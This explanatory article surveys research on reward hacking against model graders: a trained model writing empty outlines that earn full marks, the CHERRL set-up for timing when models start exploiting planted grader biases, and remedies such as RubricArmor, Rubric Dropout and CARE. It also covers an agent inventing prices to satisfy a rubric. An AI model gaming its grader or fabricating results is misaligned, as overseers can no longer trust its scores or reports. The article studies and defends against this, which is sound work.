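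Removing one trick can also lead a model to learn another. In a second run, the large model wrote its sample answers without an instruction to maximise the score. The smaller model then learned to write outlines. When asked why a solid-state drive needs no defragmentation, it told the reader to discuss performance and provide an example, and the grader gave this full marks. Regrading lowered the run's average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

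The researchers' own remedy changes how the smaller model is prepared before it is trained on scores. The smaller model writes its own answers and learns which next words the large model assigns high probability, instead of copying the large model's finished answers. After this preparation and the same training on scores, the search flagged only 1.7% of answers, and regrading lowered the average only from 0.894 to 0.889. The researchers suggest that the usual preparation may teach the model to copy claims of compliance from the sample answers, and that a lenient grader then rewards the habit.

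### Observing when reward hacking begins

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when a model starts to exploit its grader. Wang and colleagues made this visible with CHERRL, a set-up in which they planted known biases in a grader. The grader's ordinary mark and the bonus for the planted bias are separate numbers, so the researchers can see when the ordinary mark stalls while the total keeps rising.

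They date the onset to the first step at which the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers that use the trick both reach their thresholds. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they try 12 pairs and take the most common result.

They derive two measures from this. Discoverability is how quickly the model finds a bias, judged by how early the onset comes. Exploitability is how quickly the model increases its reward from the bias after the onset.

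To find out why the model discovered some biases sooner than others, the researchers measured how closely each rewarded feature was linked to good answers. They used an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun. For example, if 40% of good answers and 25% of bad ones contain a certain word, the ratio is

(0.40 / 0.60) / (0.25 / 0.75) = 2

A ratio of 1 means the rewarded feature is equally common in good and bad answers, and a ratio below 1 means it is more common in bad ones. In training on general instructions, a bonus for certain words had a ratio of 1.09, and the model was exploiting it by step 116. Self-praise had a ratio of 0.53, and the model began exploiting it only at step 478. Across the six runs in which hacking occurred, it generally began earlier when the ratio was higher, though six runs are too few to establish a general rule.

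A bonus seems easier to exploit when the model can easily produce the rewarded feature. A bonus for a strict layout led to slower growth than bonuses for other features. When asked directly for that layout, the model produced it only 66% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for the other features.

A developer could use these results to decide which tricks to watch for first, such as safety disclaimers, which are easy to write and often appear in good medical answers. But CHERRL can't show when gaming starts in a normal run, because nobody can subtract the bias from the score there. Its ordinary mark also comes from a model, which has its own biases.

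### How good the evidence is

None of the studies of remedies appears to have asked people whether the final answers were better.

| Remedy | What judged the result | Role of people |
|---|---|---|
| RubricArmor | Benchmark labels for pairs of answers; GPT-4.1 for trained models | Physicians wrote the criteria for one test |
| Rubric Dropout | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Physicians wrote the criteria for the medical test |
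| CARE | Gemini 3 Pro and public benchmarks | Annotators checked 200 reference answers and 200 decisions |
| Regrading with quotations | The training grader under new instructions | None reported |

A stronger model can catch many false passes, but it may share the training grader's biases. In RubricArmor, GPT-4.1-mini graded answers during training, and the closely related GPT-4.1 judged the results. A panel of graders from different model families wouldn't fully solve this problem, because they also share some errors.

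Results also depend on how answers are compared. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of models reversed its preference when it judged without the rubric. In the dropout study, Claude marked answers against a benchmark's criteria, so its scores would miss faults that those criteria don't cover. RubricArmor has better evidence because GPT-4.1 also compared whole answers. Its 3-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 15.6% before training to 24.3% after, compared with 18.2% after training on rubrics written in one go.

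The most useful missing test is a fairly simple one in which physicians compare answers from the original model, a model trained with a fixed rubric, and a separate model trained with each remedy. They would not see any rubric or know which model wrote each answer.

### Remedies for one rubric and one task

The shop owner isn't training a model, so dropout and CHERRL are of little use to her. Attacking the rubric is much more practical. She can ask a model for a bad price report that meets all three of her criteria, and it might produce a neat two-page table with sixty invented prices. She would see at once that something was missing and could add a criterion:

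> Every price has a link to the shop's own page. The grader opens each link and quotes the price shown there.

She also has an advantage over RubricArmor because she can decide whether a fault matters. The results suggest that she should ask for a complete bad report rather than a list of possible weaknesses. A few rounds should be enough, since accuracy in the tests rose quickly at first and then levelled off.

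A good report from last year could serve as the reference answer, as in CARE. If she does this, she should tell the grader to compare how well each report meets the criteria, or it may mark the new one down for having a different layout.

She can require quotations in any rubric and use a short program to check that each one appears in the source. To confirm that a price is real, she needs a quotation from the shop's page, because one from the report shows only that the report includes that price.

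### Whether hidden criteria are fair

An agent needs to know what its job involves. If the owner hides her two-page limit and then rejects a four-page report, the agent has failed a test it couldn't have prepared for. The SWE-bench tests that required a function called `get_annotation` had the same flaw.

Rubric Dropout is different because it is meant to change a habit rather than judge a single piece of work. The model never sees the rubric during training, and a criterion left out at one step can count at the next. CARE is harsher because breaking a new prohibition can cancel an answer's whole score. But each prohibition applies only to later answers, so CARE doesn't penalize an answer under a rule that didn't exist when the model wrote it, a protection a freelancer would also reasonably expect.

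The owner can state every requirement and still keep the benefit of surprise by hiding which parts she will check. For example, she could tell the agent that all sixty prices must be real, then look up ten at random. If six of the sixty are invented, she has about a 68% chance of finding at least one. If the agent knew which ten she had chosen, it could get those right and invent the rest.
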